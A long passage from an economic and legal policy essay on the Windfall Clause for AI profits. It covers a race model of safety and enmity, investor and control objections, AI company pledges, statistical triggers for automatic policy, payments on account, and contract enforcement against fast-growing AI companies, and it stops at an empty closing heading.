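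- Each company has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, which measures how fast it could develop transformative AI without any precautions.
- Each company chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. In a disaster, everyone gets 0.
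- If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other company gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how bad a company finds a rival's victory compared with a disaster.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the runner-up's and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the runner-up could win with a safety level just below 0.8. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 for losing safely, so it would cut its precautions. To remove this incentive, the leader has to reduce its own safety to 0.4. The runner-up could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, which is worth no more than losing (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here, that leaves a 60% chance of disaster, although both companies would prefer a safer race.

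Now suppose both companies have promised to donate half of the prize, and both value donated money 80% as much as money they win themselves. Bova and colleagues would call this a donation enmity of 0.2. Without a disaster, the winner gets 0.9 and the loser 0.65, so the loser gets 28% less than the winner instead of 50% less. The leader can raise its safety to 0.72 without tempting the runner-up to undercut it. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.47. Both give up money but gain more from the lower risk of disaster.

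In the model, the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company can gain an advantage by staying out. A company signs if it would be better off with everyone bound than with no one bound. If the companies decide before they know their own capabilities, they can guarantee full safety only by pledging the entire windfall. They will make this pledge if they don't dislike the donations too much.

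The table below applies Bova and colleagues' formulas to races with different numbers of companies, assuming an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. The last column gives the chance that the leader is far enough ahead to choose full safety without any Clause.

| Companies | Risk of disaster without a Clause | Highest donation enmity at which all would pledge everything | Chance that the leader would be safe anyway |
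|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.42 | 56% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.67 | 24% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.81 | 6% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous, because the leader's advantage is usually smaller, but they also make companies more willing to sign a pledge to donate windfall profits. With ten companies, each would pledge the whole windfall even if it considered the donations 81% as bad as a disaster. Higher enmity between companies and a lower maximum capability also make the race more dangerous and companies more willing to sign.

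Bova and colleagues then ask whether companies would regret an early promise once they learned one another's capabilities. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the leader would want to keep its promise, because its payoff would be 0.80 after pledging everything and 0.40 with no Clause. It would still try to weaken the promise, because a pledge of 65% would be enough for full safety and would raise its payoff to 0.87. They conclude that companies rarely want to withdraw, and that an early Clause is therefore credible.

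That conclusion is too strong for a race between a few companies. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead would choose full safety anyway, so the Clause costs it money and gives it nothing. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a leader loses by signing, but their formulas imply that this happens in 56% of two-company races. The leader most likely to earn a windfall would then also have the most reason to escape the Clause. A binding signature is most useful in this case, provided the companies signed before anyone knew who would lead.

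The size of the promise also matters, because a Clause cheap enough for companies to sign may do little to slow a race. In the $5 trillion example, the company gives away about a tenth of its profit. Giving away that share would raise the leader's safety in the two-company example only from 0.40 to 0.44.

Takeoff speed affects how realistic several of the model's assumptions are. The model assumes a single race with one winner, which fits a fast takeoff much better than a slow one, where rivals have years to copy each other's work. But a fast takeoff leaves little time to persuade every competitor, including those in other countries, to sign. A slow takeoff allows more time, but new companies can enter the race after the others have signed, and under an all-or-nothing rule any one of them could stop the Clause from taking effect. If automated research increases the leader's advantage, the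 leader also comes closer to having no reason to sign.

The model also assumes that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. Bova and colleagues therefore argue that a company's willingness to sign does not depend on how likely a windfall is, because the cost of signing and the safety benefit rise together. This is a good reply to the worry about timing if a company fears a disaster and believes the Clause would make its rivals more careful. It doesn't apply to a chip maker such as NVIDIA, which could earn a windfall by supplying every competitor without joining the race.

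### Would investors go elsewhere?

If only some companies sign, investors may prefer those that haven't. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this a serious problem because it would put the more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. Their best answer is to let a company pay in shares and issue new preferred shares to later investors, who would then have a stronger claim to windfall profits than the recipients of the donations.

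The former equity analyst who criticised the Clause's rates also argued that this would not help. Paying in shares makes little difference, because a company that owes $1 billion in cash can sell shares to raise it, and one that hands over $1 billion of shares can buy the same number back. Seniority also makes little difference, because it decides who gets paid first when a company is short of money, and the Clause applies only when the company has more money than any company in history. The new investors would still receive a smaller part of the profits.

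The Clause could instead exempt all shares issued after signing. If a company with 80 shares signed and then issued ten more, a top rate of 50% would fall to 44%. New investors would lose nothing, but the company could escape almost all of its obligation by issuing more shares and using the proceeds to buy back the old ones. A start-up that raised money many times might reach the stock market with the Clause covering only 1% of its shares. O'Keefe accepted that the explanation had been confusing and said later advice favoured another method. The company would issue very low-ranking shares to a trust when it signed, while they were worth little. New investors would then know exactly what they were buying, though they would still have to share the windfall.

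Financial engineering can't remove the cost, so that part of the objection is correct, but investors wouldn't necessarily leave. As with a profit cap, the company could sell its shares at a lower price. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so it may well need more capital. To raise $300 billion, a company worth $1 trillion would normally have to sell 23.1% of itself. If the Clause reduced its value by $96 billion, it would have to sell 24.9%. The disadvantage becomes serious when a rival is equally capable and the race is close enough for a slightly higher cost of capital to decide it.

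### Who controls the donations

Another worry is that the Clause might make managers race harder. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* makes this argument, and a commenter there gives the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of the company. Without a Clause, the executive receives 10% of the profits. With a 50% Clause and control over the donations, the executive receives 5% personally and decides how to spend another 50%. The executive can't spend the donated money on personal luxuries, but people that rich often care more about politics or favourite causes. Rival executives would be alarmed by a political opponent directing trillions of dollars, and would try harder to win.

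The model of Bova and colleagues assumes that winners and losers value the donations equally, and its results depend on that assumption. Suppose instead that the winner values money it controls as much as its own profits, while the loser dislikes the winner's causes as much as the winner's profits. The payoffs are then the same as without a Clause, so safety doesn't improve. If the loser finds the donations 80% as bad as a disaster and the Clause takes half the prize, safety in the two-company example falls from 0.40 to 0.31.

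The remedy is for companies to name the recipients in advance, and ideally to all name the same ones. A commenter on *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* pointed out that O'Keefe and colleagues had already sketched trusts outside the company's control. The post's author replied that the criticism was about what companies would do in practice, and knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust. The post's criticism is persuasive against a badly designed Clause but not against all Clauses. It also applies to the pledges AI companies have made since.

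### The record so far

No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest equivalent is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October 2026. According to *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund will receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, for a stake of up to 15%. If each is measured from the original baseline, it would allow 18 additions, for a stake of up to 41%.

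The rising stake resembles a windfall function based on market value, but Anthropic owns the fund, and its board can decide whether to add the extra shares. Until the fund gives something away, the shares have not really left the company, and there is no outside distributor that could sue for them. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor quoted by Pollard and Grantham-Philips, says the plan "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

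The fund is a limited liability company rather than a charity, so it can pay individuals directly but does not have to distribute at least 5% of its assets a year, as foundations must. Anthropic rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, which answers part of the race objection. Whether the rest of the objection holds depends on who chooses the recipients. Mowshowitz expects the founders to control Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, so they may also have the final say over the fund.

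Personal pledges are even less binding. Anthropic's seven founders, whose shares are worth about $99 billion, have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. But the company describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable in its filing, as Sataua reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). Elon Musk has promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

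Companies have also changed their promises as the stakes rose. OpenAI gave up its profit caps, and in February 2026 Anthropic loosened a safety policy. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer commit to delaying some potentially dangerous research on its own in certain circumstances. The earlier commitment was public but not legally binding.

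Even a binding contract can be changed or ended if both sides agree. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained terms that depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). In February 2026, the two companies said the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later, they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. Willison (2026) interprets this as the end of the AGI clause. The companies changed the terms before AGI was achieved, and nobody else had a right to object. Any change to a Windfall Clause, like any change to a profit cap, should therefore require an outsider's consent.

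Google set a more encouraging precedent. As it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2004, it announced that it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that it followed through the next year. A first public share sale is a good time for such a promise because new investors can allow for it in the price they pay. A promise made later will cost millions of new shareholders money they were counting on. Anthropic filed for a first public sale in October 2026, and OpenAI plans its own for 2027.

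Regulators can also obtain a binding promise when a company needs something from them. OpenAI made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. None of these concessions is a profit-sharing formula, but similar leverage could secure one. A smaller Clause may be more realistic for a company that now finds the full one too expensive. If windfall profits have a 1% chance of arriving and are four years away, a company willing to bear an expected cost of $5 billion could promise about $76 billion a year instead of $488 billion.

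## Writing triggers that act in time

A government can also pass a law whose provisions take effect only when a published figure crosses a set threshold. Legislators then do the slow work of drafting and negotiating before the need is urgent, and they don't have to guess how fast takeoff will be.

Suppose a law has two triggers. A public wealth fund starts buying shares once the capital share passes 43%, and unemployment benefits last longer once unemployment passes 8.5%. In Anthropic's modest scenario for 2030, the capital share is 40.6% and unemployment hardly changes, so neither provision takes effect. In the substantial scenario, the figures are 43.9% and 4.6%, so only the fund starts buying. In the extreme scenario, they are 54.8% and nearly 12%, so both provisions take effect. The fund would start buying even in a slow takeoff in which all the gains go to capital. If the capital share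 started at 40% and followed the capital-wins scenario of Dynan and colleagues, it would pass 43% after about five years.

Senate Democrats have already proposed something close to the second trigger. Their October bill would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, instead of the current maximum of 26, when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

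### Three schemes

In October 2025 Anthropic sorted nine groups of policy ideas by the pace of disruption. Training grants and faster building permits suited nearly every scenario. Help for displaced workers and taxes on computing power or tokens suited moderate disruption, and public wealth funds and new taxes suited the fastest scenarios. Anthropic set no numerical thresholds, so a legislature could not use the list to decide when to move from one group to the next.

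The *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, ties three tiers of policy to unemployment. The first applies at about 5%, the second at about 10% and the third above historical peaks. Anthropic chose unemployment as the main trigger because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly, but it also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of income. The main measure in the second tier is longer unemployment benefits, and Anthropic would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers, provided they apply to every firm. New tax bases, a basic income and public wealth funds are candidates for the third tier, though Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate any of them.

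The third tier starts too late for windfall sharing. US unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, so the "nearly 12%" in Anthropic's extreme scenario would not exceed the historical peak. In that scenario, the economy would grow 15% a year and capital would receive more than half of national income, yet the country would still be in the second tier. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by putting capital accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies, in the first tier. The accounts need years to grow, so they have to start before any disruption is visible.

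OpenAI proposed automatic support in April 2026. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* would first make existing benefit programmes work properly, then add cash, training and wage insurance that expand when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". The summary doesn't define the thresholds. Setting them would require deciding which job losses AI had caused, which is hard when a company cuts staff because of AI, a weak economy and a lost contract. Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns against limiting help to particular industries, as an earlier US programme for workers hurt by trade did. If a benefit depended only on the unemployment rate, no one would have to decide what caused the job losses.

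Dynan and colleagues suggest a separate trigger for each policy. Help for displaced workers would begin if unemployment stayed above a preset level, and public purchases of shares would begin if capital's share of income rose above its own preset level. They don't propose figures. Of the three schemes, theirs is the best suited to windfall sharing, because the share purchases don't depend on mass unemployment. If AI enriched shareholders while most people kept their jobs at stagnant wages, the government would still start buying.

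### What to measure

The table below compares six possible measures, based on the usual US publication schedules. A measure that moves before the windfall gives more time to act but is more likely to be wrong.

| Measure | Publication delay | Size of revisions | Ease of manipulation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | About a week after the month ends | Small for the national rate, larger for states | Hard, but it omits people who stop looking for work | Usually after the windfall begins |
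| Capital share | Two to three months after the quarter ends | Can be large relative to the rise that matters | Hard for a company, but officials can dispute the definition | During or after |
| GDP growth | About a month after the quarter ends | Around a percentage point for a quarter's annualised growth | Hard | After, or not at all |
| Company profit as a share of GWP | Usually three to eight weeks after the quarter ends | Small, unless the company restates its accounts | Fairly easy, by changing when it spends | At the same time |
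| Market value | None for listed companies | None | Hard to hold down for long | Before, though the windfall may never come |
| AI's share of AI research | No regular publication | Very large | Easy, because the developers hold the data | Before, possibly by years |

Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* criticises Anthropic's choice of unemployment as a measure, saying that it lags and gives only a lower bound on the number of people affected. For example, suppose 5 people in a workforce of 100 are unemployed and AI then replaces another 6. If all 6 look for work, unemployment rises to 11%. If 4 of them give up looking, statisticians count 7 unemployed people in a workforce of 96, or 7.3%, and a trigger set at 8.5% is not reached. Windfall Trust suggests hiring and participation as better measures. Hiring may fall first, since a company can stop recruiting graduates long before it dismisses anyone.

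The capital share is closest to what a windfall rule is meant to correct, but it is hard to measure. Statisticians have to decide, for instance, how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the van and tools. The capital share in the substantial scenario is only 0.9 points above the 43% line in the example, so a modest revision could put it below the line. The share can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Labour's share of US business income fell by more than three points between 2000 and the early 2010s, well before AI could have been responsible.

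GDP growth figures arrive late and might not show the change at all. Fortune (2026) reported Sam Altman's prediction that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". If a family replaces a $100 tutoring session with a $5 AI lesson and doesn't spend the savings elsewhere, GDP in current dollars falls by $95. Price-adjusted GDP should stay the same or rise, but only if statisticians treat the two lessons as the same product. A law that uses GDP should therefore specify the price-adjusted figure and should never make every other provision depend on GDP growth.

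A company's profit as a share of gross world product (GWP) measures the windfall itself, which makes it useful for deciding what the company owes but means it gives no advance warning. Market value is better for preparing. Altman has proposed a levy based directly on market value, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value. A company that stayed above the threshold for ten years would give up about 22% of its equity. One that crossed it during a bubble and fell back the next year would give up only 2.5%, so the levy would limit the damage from a false alarm even if nobody detected it.

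AI's share of AI research would give the earliest warning of fast takeoff, but it is by far the hardest to measure. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was so uncertain that a trigger set at a twofold speed-up could come far too early or far too late. Faster research may also produce no windfall. Windfall Trust describes a model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues in which automating research has little economic effect if it speeds up only narrow abilities, such as AI research itself. AI's share of research could reasonably trigger extra reporting or a legislative session, but not a tax.

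### How old accounts shrink the base

Even with a well-chosen trigger, the payment will be too small if it is calculated from old accounts. If profit grows by a factor of m each year and the accounts are d years old, the payment is based on only 1/mᵈ of current profit. The table below shows this fraction for the growth rates in the earlier examples.

| Payment depends on | Slow (15% growth a year) | Gradual (50% growth a year) | Fast (profit triples each year) |
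|---|---|---|---|
| Profit two years ago | 76% of current profit | 44% | 11% |
| Profit last year | 87% | 67% | 33% |
| Profit last quarter | 97% | 90% | 76% |

Suppose a company earned $300 billion last year and earns $900 billion this year, and, for simplicity, that it owes 20% of all its profit. It would owe $180 billion on this year's profit. If the law uses last year's accounts, it pays $60 billion, which is 6.7% of what it is earning. Under slow takeoff, the same delay would reduce the effective rate only to 17.4%.

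The remedy is to collect quarterly payments on account, which are provisional payments that the company and the government correct once the year's accounts are ready. If each payment depends on the previous quarter's profit, the company pays about $137 billion during the year and the remaining $43 billion afterwards. A Windfall Clause could copy the method from US law, which already requires large companies to estimate their tax for the current year and pay it in four instalments.

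Payments on account can also be too high. Suppose a chip maker earns $200 billion in the first quarter and pays $40 billion, but the shortage ends and it loses $150 billion over the rest of the year. Its profit for the year is $50 billion and it owes only $10 billion, so it is due a refund of $30 billion. A fund that had already given the money away could not repay it. The fund should hold back part of each payment until the accounts are final, and a larger part for companies with volatile profits.

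Confirming the trigger takes time as well. A cautious law might require profits to stay above the line for two quarters, wait six weeks for the accounts and start charging in the following quarter. Charging would then begin about six months after the end of the first quarter above the line. Over those six months, profits would have grown by 7% in the slow case and 73% in the fast one. The law can keep these checks and still collect the revenue from the waiting period by backdating the charge to the start of the first quarter above the line. Investors would have less cause to object than they did to past backdated taxes, since the rule would have been public for years.

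### The record of automatic unemployment benefits

The US Extended Benefits programme has used an automatic trigger since 1970. It adds 13 or 20 weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high enough. *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (Congdon and Vroman, 2021) examines how the programme performed in the Great Recession of 2007–2009 and the years of high unemployment that followed.

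By default, the programme starts when 5% of insured workers are claiming benefits and this rate is at least 120% of its level in the same period of either of the previous two years. States may also use a survey-based unemployment rate, which must be at least 6.5% and at least 110% of its level in either of those years. Between 2008 and 2012, 42 of the 53 state and territorial programmes paid extended benefits at some point, so the trigger did respond.

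It worked largely because Congress fixed it during the crisis. States normally pay half the cost, and only 12 had adopted the easier, survey-based trigger. After a 2009 law moved nearly all the cost to the federal government, 26 more states and the District of Columbia adopted it. Congdon and Vroman cite an estimate that these late adoptions accounted for more than two-thirds of first payments from the programme between 2008 and 2012. Many states had trouble reprogramming their computers to use the new measure.

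The comparison with earlier years caused another failure. If unemployment rises from 5% to 10% and stays there, it is well above at least one of the earlier figures for two years. In the third year, both comparison years are also at 10%, so the benefits would stop unless unemployment reached 11%. In 2010 Congress let states look back three years instead of two. A windfall rule that required the capital share to keep rising could fail in the same way, because it would stop applying if the share settled at 55%.

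Congress also created a separate emergency programme, which had paid $230 billion by the end of 2013, compared with $29.5 billion from the automatic one. Congress extended the emergency programme repeatedly but sometimes too late, so payments stopped three times in 2010, once for seven weeks. In MIT's *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, the economist Jonathan Gruber says this kind of uncertainty harms people.

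Despite these lapses, Congress's improvised extensions of unemployment benefits reached people when jobs were scarcer, on average, than under automatic designs with a similar total cost. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber found this in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* by simulating 18 automatic designs for 2001–2015. Making the extensions automatic would have cost almost nothing extra, because Congress extended benefits in every recession anyway.

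That last finding probably doesn't carry over to AI windfalls. Congress doesn't routinely tax windfalls in booms, so an automatic levy would change whether they are taxed, not only when. A trigger that takes money from companies is also easier to repeal than one that pays voters. From 1997, a formula automatically limited Medicare's payments to doctors, but Congress overrode it 17 times before abolishing it in 2015. A levy is more likely to survive if its revenue already goes to people who would miss it.

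### False alarms, missed alarms and switching off

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues also tested triggers that respond as soon as unemployment starts to rise, usually set at half a percentage point above the lowest level of the past year. When the national rate set off the trigger, unemployment in individual states rose by at least another point within six months in about half the cases, and it never fell. When each state used its own rate, unemployment often stayed level or fell afterwards. These false alarms happened partly because early state figures are unreliable. Waiting for a high level of unemployment avoids most of them but delays the response. The national rate didn't reach 6.5% until October 2008, ten months into the recession. In that time, a company whose profits triple every year would multiply its profits by two and a half.

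How early a trigger should respond depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false alarm does harm F and a missed alarm does harm M, the government should act once the probability that the alarm is real exceeds F / (F + M). For example, if extending benefits unnecessarily wastes $10 billion and failing to extend them in a real crisis does $90 billion of harm, the government should extend them once the probability passes 10%. If a mistaken equity levy does as much harm as a missed one, it should wait until the probability passes 50%. Triggers should therefore be more sensitive for payments that are easy to stop than for permanent transfers of property.

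Unemployment alone would be a poor trigger for a levy on AI companies. It reached 10% in October 2009 and 14.7% in April 2020, and AI caused neither rise. Requiring both high unemployment and high AI profits would have prevented these false alarms, but it would miss a windfall that left most people in work. It is simpler to use profits or market value to trigger the levy, and unemployment to trigger help for displaced workers.

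A policy's switch-off threshold needs to be lower than its switch-on threshold, or small movements will keep starting and stopping the policy. For example, benefits that begin when unemployment reaches 8.5% might end only after it has stayed below 6.5% for six months. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues distinguish a hard landing, in which people lose their remaining weeks of benefits as soon as the trigger turns off, from a soft one, in which they keep some or all of them. Congress chose an extremely hard landing in January 2014, when the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. The Economic Policy Institute counts 27 states where unemployment that year was still too high to meet a 6% switch-off threshold.

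Anthropic argues that support should end when the labour market recovers from a temporary shock, but that if demand for human work has fallen for good, some early measures could do harm by tying income more closely to jobs. It expects to phase out some of its first- and second-tier policies if conditions approach the third tier. A law would therefore have to specify which provisions end when conditions improve and which end when they worsen. A fund that buys shares should stop buying when it is switched off, but it should not have to sell, because it would be selling just as AI profits fell short of expectations.

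### Who certifies the measure

Someone has to declare that the figure has crossed the threshold, and billions of dollars may depend on that declaration. OpenAI and Microsoft had a definition of artificial general intelligence in their contract and still negotiated away the terms that depended on it. A law should name the exact data series and the agency that publishes it. It should also specify that the first estimate counts and that later revisions change only future payments. It should not let officials decide whether the circumstances are exceptional.

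Even official statistics are vulnerable. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, on the day the bureau published weak job figures. The government shutdown that autumn left the country without an unemployment rate for October. A trigger therefore needs a backup measure, such as state benefit claims, and companies or citizens need to be able to ask a court to enforce the trigger.

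No agency yet publishes a figure for the share of AI research done by AI. OpenAI (2026) wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, to prioritize monitoring progress towards self-improving AI. Anthropic proposes a small government unit to track AI's economic effects, and reporting requirements for AI developers, including itself. Both ideas would help, provided the unit can check the companies' records, because a developer that expects a levy when AI does half its research has a reason to report a share just below half.

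### Waiting for evidence or acting early

The best argument for waiting is that a government can then aim at the problem that occurs. Policies for mass unemployment would be mostly wasted if AI mainly widened the gap between high and low earners. The evidence so far doesn't settle which problem is coming. Windfall Trust reports that firms using AI intensively have grown their headcount by 10–12% compared with similar firms. That may mean that AI creates jobs, that these firms are taking business from rivals, or that growing firms buy more AI. The history of unemployment benefits also supports waiting, since Congress timed its extensions better than most formulas would have.

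But Congress could recognise a recession because it had seen many before. Dynan and colleagues compare AI with the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that cost many American factory workers their jobs. Much of the policy debate began only after the damage was entrenched, because it took time to collect the data and more time to agree on a response. They think delay could be especially harmful if capital takes most of the gains, because by the time the data confirmed it, the people who had gained might be powerful enough to block a remedy.

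Besides modest share purchases, they would consider starting limited help for displaced workers now, so the government could later expand a programme that already had staff and rules. They think the costs might be low even if the more disruptive scenarios never occurred, because workers will keep losing jobs to trade and older technologies.

Waiting is the better policy for anything expensive or permanent under slow takeoff, since a few years' delay does little harm and the government will learn a great deal, but under fast takeoff it amounts to deciding not to act. A trigger lets a legislature wait for evidence without having to reconvene when it arrives, but companies and investors will react before the trigger is reached. If traders know that a public fund will buy shares when capital's share of income reaches 43%, they will start buying at 42% and the fund will pay a higher price. A fund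 that starts making small, steady purchases now and speeds up at the trigger would lose less to these traders, and it would give the public some shares at today's prices even if the statistics arrive late.

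## Enforcing payment against a fast-growing company

Under the 2020 example function, a company whose profit equals 2% of gross world product (GWP) owes $268 billion a year. With that much money at stake, it can afford almost any amount of legal advice on how to avoid paying. Some methods of avoiding payment are lawful, and others may be profitable even if a court eventually rules against the company.

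### Shifting, emptying and hiding profit

The simplest way to avoid paying is to book the profit in another company. Because the formula applies to each company separately, splitting a profit of $2.56 trillion among five sister companies would cut the bill from $268 billion to $19 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore have the parent company sign the agreement, and would apply the formula to the combined profits of the parent and all its subsidiaries, wherever they are. Accounting rules make the combined profit easier to measure, because a parent's income statement includes the earnings of the companies it controls.

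A gap remains for companies that have the same owners but no common parent. A contract could count their profits too, but the company that signed might not have the money to pay what it owed on them. English courts will at least disregard the separate legal identity of a company that exists only to evade a contract. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man who had agreed to sell land changed his mind and transferred it to a company he controlled, and the court ordered him and the company to complete the sale.

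A company can't reduce what it owes by paying dividends first, because the formula uses profit before dividends, but it could leave itself without the cash to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues note that dividends have to come out of a company's surplus after allowing for its debts, so a company that paid out all its assets to avoid a binding Clause would break the law. *England & Wales & Windfalls* also dismisses the worry under English law. But a company that expects to owe $268 billion next year could pay out its cash this year, before the debt exists. The contract should limit dividends and share buybacks until the company has set aside the next payment.

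Using the AI internally is harder to stop because it breaks no promise. Suppose a developer could sell $500 billion of AI services a year at a cost of $200 billion, but uses half of its computing power for its own research instead. Its costs stay the same and its revenue halves, so its profit falls from $300 billion to $50 billion and it owes nothing. The research may be worth far more to shareholders than the lost sales. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to be able to reinvest prudently without being penalized under the Clause, which is reasonable but makes it easier to avoid payment this way. A contract could charge the company for internal use as if it were a customer, but there may be no outside price for its newest models. Payment in shares works better, provided investors know enough about the research to value it.

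### Can a sale help shareholders?

A company might also sell its AI to a buyer that hasn't signed the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this can't help its shareholders. In their example, the AI is worth $X trillion and the Clause takes two-thirds, which leaves shareholders $X/3 trillion. The sale price counts as profit, so the Clause takes two-thirds of that too, and shareholders lose money if the AI sells for less than $X trillion.

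More generally, let V be the value of the AI if the company keeps it, S the sale price and t the fraction that goes to the Clause. Shareholders get (1 − t)V from keeping the AI and (1 − t)S from selling it. They gain only if S is greater than V, and then the distributor gains as well. The algebra is right, but it needs three assumptions:

- the Clause takes the same fraction of the sale price as of the profits it replaces
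- the whole price passes through the company's accounts as profit
- the buyer and the seller have different owners

The example function violates the first assumption. Suppose an AI business has a 4% chance of earning $2.56 trillion a year forever and is otherwise worthless. If a permanent income is worth ten times its yearly amount, as in the 2020 report's cost estimate, the business is worth about $1 trillion today. If the company keeps it, the expected payments are worth $107 billion. If the company sells it for $1 trillion, the gain falls in the 1% bracket and the company owes about $9 billion. The sale leaves shareholders nearly $100 billion better off, even with an honest valuation, and the distributor gets nothing more if the windfall arrives.

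A late sale would instead increase what the company owes. Once the windfall is certain, the business is worth $25.6 trillion, and selling at that price would push the company far into the 50% bracket. It would owe $8.7 trillion, compared with about $2.7 trillion in today's money if it kept the business. The danger is therefore that the company sells early, while the price still looks ordinary.

A sale is even more attractive if the same people own both the company and the buyer. If the AI is worth $3 trillion and the Clause takes two-thirds, shareholders get $1 trillion by keeping it. If the company sells it to the buyer for $300 billion, they keep $100 billion of the price and $2.7 trillion of value that the Clause no longer covers. English courts can undo a sale that a debtor makes at far too low a price in order to cheat a creditor. But the distributor would have to prove what the AI was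 worth on the day of the sale, when few people may have thought it was worth that much.

A better protection is a term that forbids the company from selling or exclusively licensing its main AI systems unless the buyer signs the Clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls* also suggests requiring a day's notice before certain transfers of intellectual property, so that the distributor can ask a court to stop them. A day is very short, but without notice the rights could be transferred before anyone outside the company knew.

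Publicity would make it harder for a buyer to claim it had never heard of the Clause. But *England & Wales & Windfalls* advises companies against loudly advertising that they have signed, in case the UK competition authority sees this as an invitation to rivals to compete less. A company could avoid this conflict by privately notifying the most likely buyers.

### What a court could order

Forbidding a sale does little if a court won't act when the company sells anyway. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of the series *Towards a Worldwide, Wateright Windfall Clause*, treats the lack of useful remedies as one of the Windfall Clause's most serious problems. The analysis concerns English law. Its author was a law student who shelved the project in 2023, so it is better read as a warning than as settled legal opinion.

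If the company has already earned the windfall and doesn't pay, the distributor has a straightforward claim for the overdue money. A breach before the windfall, such as an early sale, is more difficult. English courts award damages to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise, and they usually value the loss as of the day of the breach. They count a loss only if it was "not unlikely" when the parties signed, and they ignore chances that amount to "remote speculation".

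Suppose the lost payments would have been worth $2.7 trillion if the windfall had arrived, and the true chance of that was 5%. The distributor's expected loss is then about $134 billion. A judge who puts the chance at 0.1% would award $2.7 billion, and one who finds the loss too speculative would award nothing. The distributor also has to prove its case from records that the company holds. A faster takeoff makes this harder, because a claim that a company is about to earn 1% of GWP can sound absurd until a few months before it comes true. Asking the court to enforce the contract first helps a little, because the court may then value the loss at a later date, perhaps after the windfall.

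Specific performance, an order to carry out the promise, would avoid the need to value anything. But an English court may refuse it for a promise to pay money because damages are enough. The court also won't order performance of a promise for which the distributor gave nothing in return. And it won't order a company to break a contract with an innocent buyer, so if the company has sold its AI to one, the distributor may be unable to claim it.

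Under these conditions, a company may do better by breaking the promise and fighting the claim in court. If it expects a 30% chance of having to pay the $268 billion, the expected cost of not paying is about $80 billion plus legal fees. To deter this, the contract would have to make the company pay about 3.3 times what it owed (1/0.3) if it lost. English courts refuse to enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest, so they might not enforce such a term.

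The series' author proposes several repairs:

- a panel of experts, named in advance, decides how likely the windfall was
- the contract states that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect
- the distributor gives something in return, so that the promise is not a pure gift
- the contract names specific performance as the main remedy
- the company promises a special class of shares instead of cash

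The paper also raises doubts about some of these measures. A company would push for sceptics on the panel, a court would more likely than not strike out the statement about a realistic prospect, and judges dislike contracts that specify which remedy to grant. Paying in shares is the most promising measure, because English courts are more willing to order the delivery of something that can't be bought elsewhere. Giving the company something in return is also cheap and easy.

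American law makes it easier to enforce a promised gift. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the standard example: if a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, her estate still owes the rest. They conclude that the Clause would bind a company even if the distributor offered nothing in return, but this doesn't solve the problem of valuing a windfall that hasn't happened.

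The distributor is the obvious party to sue the company, but it might be afraid to do so or accept a poor settlement. A 1999 English statute lets a contract give named outsiders the right to enforce it, and generally stops the original parties from cancelling that right once the outsiders have accepted it. A Clause could give this right to a few governments or international agencies. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention a proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne for "contract plaintiffs", outsiders with a right to monitor a charity and sue its managers. Usually only a state attorney general can do so. A contract plaintiff could act against a distributor that let the company pay less than it owed.

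### If the company is stronger than the court

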